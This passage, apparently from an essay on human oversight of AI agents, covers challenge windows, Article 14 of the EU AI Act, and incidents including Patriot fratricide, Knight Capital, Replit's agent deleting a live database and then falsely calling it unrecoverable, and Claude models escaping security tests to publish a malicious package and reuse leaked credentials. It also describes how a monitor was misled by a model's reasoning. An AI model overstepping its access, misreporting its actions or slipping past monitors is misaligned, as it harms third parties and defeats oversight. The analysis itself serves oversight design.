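After another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on with a new approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. People who object during a challenge window need the same choice. Otherwise, an engineer who cancels the deletion of a server may find that the agent has emptied the server's disks instead.

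Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than having people approve each action or leaving the decisions to a model. Most of their rules were "ask" rules, which sent the decision back to a person at the time of the action, and people then approved most of the overreach themselves.

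### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias.

Most coding agents probably fall outside this duty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) surveys common uses of agents and lists no high-risk trigger for coding agents. Agents that screen job applications or assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk. The Act has no separate legal category for agents, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about them.

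Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers wrote this requirement for only one use, which suggests that a veto can be enough for others. For example, a hiring agent might hold each rejection for two days while recruiters who have time to read it can cancel it. This could plausibly meet the human oversight requirement because the recruiters can override the output before it takes effect.

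Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. If the recruiters open only 5% of the rejections, they can override the rest but never do, so their oversight may not be effective. An AI reviewer could help them find the doubtful cases, but it can't replace them, because the oversight must come from people. Execute-first would be harder to defend, since a recruiter can reinstate a rejected candidate but can't withdraw the email, and the candidate may have taken another job. Nannini and colleagues also see a risk that reinforcement learning will produce agents that evade oversight, in which case the recruiters might never see the cases that matter.

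Hiring agents are also subject to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. A rejection that takes effect because nobody opened it looks very much like such a decision. To be safe, the employer would need evidence that a person had considered each rejection, and collecting that evidence would take most of the time that default acceptance was meant to save.

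## Cases in which the objection came too late

In each of the four cases below, somebody could have stopped or limited the harm but didn't in time. None involved a formal challenge window. The Patriot missile system comes closest, because in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In the other three, software acted at once and people could only limit or repair the damage.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

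During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F-18 in April, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on its author's more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Automatic mode is therefore held execution with a very short window for objections.

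An RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide and launched a missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the aircraft had been a missile.

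By this account the crew decided to fire, so the Tornado case looks more like a hurried approval before the launch than a missed veto. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, describes Patriot's operation in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. These accounts leave some doubt about how much the crew decided.

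The battery's crew also lacked information that might have changed their minds. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its pilot and navigator didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see what was happening in the wider airspace.

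After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile homed in on the F-18 instead.

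Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives the number of seconds available in the F-18 case. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they were firing at an aircraft.

The second look failed because a single order both prepared the launchers and released the hold. A company could make the same mistake with a paused review queue. If restarting the queue runs every action whose challenge window expired during the pause, an engineer who restarts it only to inspect it will approve all those actions by accident.

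Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in the war, and by Hawley's count 2 of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. That share is high because real threats were so rare. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two mistakes is a low error rate. False alarms make up a high share of AI reviewers' alarms for the same reason.

After the second loss, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for every shot. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the change to prior approval effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much damage the change would have allowed.

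### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a software fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the sequence of events in its enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth |
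| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | The first of 97 automated emails reports an error |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see unusual positions building up |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the faulty orders |

The eighth server still had an old function that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In response to 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares.

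The emails gave Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened. They named the order system and the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC's order doesn't give the number of similar emails staff received on a normal day, so it's hard to judge how much these should have stood out.

People noticed the problem almost as soon as trading began, but took far too long to work out the cause. Knight's monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not their limits, and its figures fell behind as trading increased. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders once it was exceeded. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, adding $2 million in less than a second on average, so only an automatic stop could have acted fast enough to enforce the limit.

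Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight had no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's rule, which requires a pause if nobody can rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, would still have allowed two-thirds of the bad trading time. Staff need permission to stop a system this fast before they find the cause of a fault.

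### Replit's coding agent, 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). But this was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data. At the time, Replit used the same database for testing and for live data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

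The exact time between the deletion and its discovery is unclear. In a post quoted by beardyw in *Replit AI Coding Tool Causes Data Loss Despite Instructions*, Lemkin raises the possibility that the deletion happened "between my last session and now", which suggests that Lemkin was away at the time. Either way, Lemkin had no chance to object beforehand and could only try to reverse the deletion.

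The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, and then that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) instead describes a manual recovery. The accounts differ on the method but agree that the data was recoverable. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback included database changes.

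Lemkin still lost time. heise online puts the loss at around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for all the time spent building the app before the deletion, so the true loss may have been smaller.

The agent's false claim that the deletion couldn't be reversed could have done more damage than the deletion itself if Lemkin had believed it and given up on recovering the data. When an agent's actions take effect before review, a challenger needs to know quickly whether they can be reversed. The agent that made the mistake is a poor source for that, so the backup system should show it directly.

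Replit responded by separating the test database from the live one. According to the company's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live ("production") database. However, when a user publishes an app, any tables the agent has deleted from the test database are deleted from the live one too. Publishing is now the approval step, and a user who doesn't check what has changed could still approve a deletion.

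### Claude's security tests, 2026

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model's task was to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, without any messages from a person.

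The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's longer assessment in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models broke out of a test |
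| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing 141,006 test runs and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident, which its first search missed |

The earliest April runs went undiscovered for about three months or more, and the January incident for at least six months. The review began because another company had disclosed a similar problem, not because of an alarm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

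There was time to object in the most serious case. Within its first 70 actions, Claude Mythos 5 decided to put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers get most of their packages. It didn't publish the package until about action 1,400 of 1,881. If the actions were evenly spaced, even a ten-hour run would have left about seven hours between the decision and the upload.

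PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the database of the company that ran it. A dependency cooldown would have protected ordinary users from this package, but not the scanners that cooldowns rely on to find malware.

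In the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another configuration mistake. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run and meanwhile broke into a third party's system. An objection from the agent itself is an unusually good warning, but no person or program was there to receive this one.

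Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that it built after the incidents, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an unreleased research model's.

A monitor that reads records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. But removing the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because the same monitor would have caught the research model mainly from what that model had written about the harm it was causing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning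 and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added message reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An objection sent as a message can therefore lose its effect as the agent keeps working, so the reviewer should also remove the agent's access.

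### What would have helped

| Case | Who could have objected | Time they had | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Battery crew | About a minute | Too little time and information |
| F-18 | Tactical director and battery crews | No published figure | An order to prepare released the hold |
| Knight | Technical staff and managers | 89 minutes before trading, then 45 during it | Unread warnings and no enforced limit |
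| Replit | Lemkin | None before the deletion | The freeze was only an instruction |
| Claude | Anthropic and its testing partner | Hours in each run | Nobody was watching |

A longer window would clearly have helped only the Tornado crew. Knight's staff had an hour and a half but didn't read the emails, so another hour would have made no difference. The Claude runs lasted long enough for a person to step in, but coverage was zero, so a longer window wouldn't have helped.

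Enforced limits would have done more. Knight's $2 million limit needed to block orders, Lemkin needed a freeze that cut off the agent's access to live data, and Anthropic needed test systems that couldn't reach the internet. These limits work even if nobody notices the problem. Patriot is harder to fix this way, because a limit strict enough to protect every friendly aircraft might also stop the system from defending troops against a real missile.

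### The objections that worked

These cases can't show how often timely objections prevent harm, because people rarely publish a report when an engineer cancels a bad deletion. Suppose one company's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and reviewers stop 990, while another's attempt 20 and reviewers stop 10. Each company has ten failures to report, although the first stops 99% of harmful actions and the second only half. The Patriot reports give the number of enemy missiles the system engaged, but not the number of mistaken engagements operators halted.

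Anthropic's second, much wider search of about 481 million records found no other incident as serious as the four. This is some evidence that such incidents are rare, but many of the records came from settings where the model could not reach outside systems. The search also does not show how often a reviewer would have objected in time, because nobody was reviewing the runs live.

Investigators' explanations can be wrong too. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that they weren't in a simulation and had acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate the incidents. Knight agreed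 to pay $12 million to settle its case, without admitting or denying the findings about its controls (SEC, 2013).

A company could log every action its reviewers cancel and have an arbiter later judge which of them would have caused harm. It could then compare the number of successful objections with the number of known failures.
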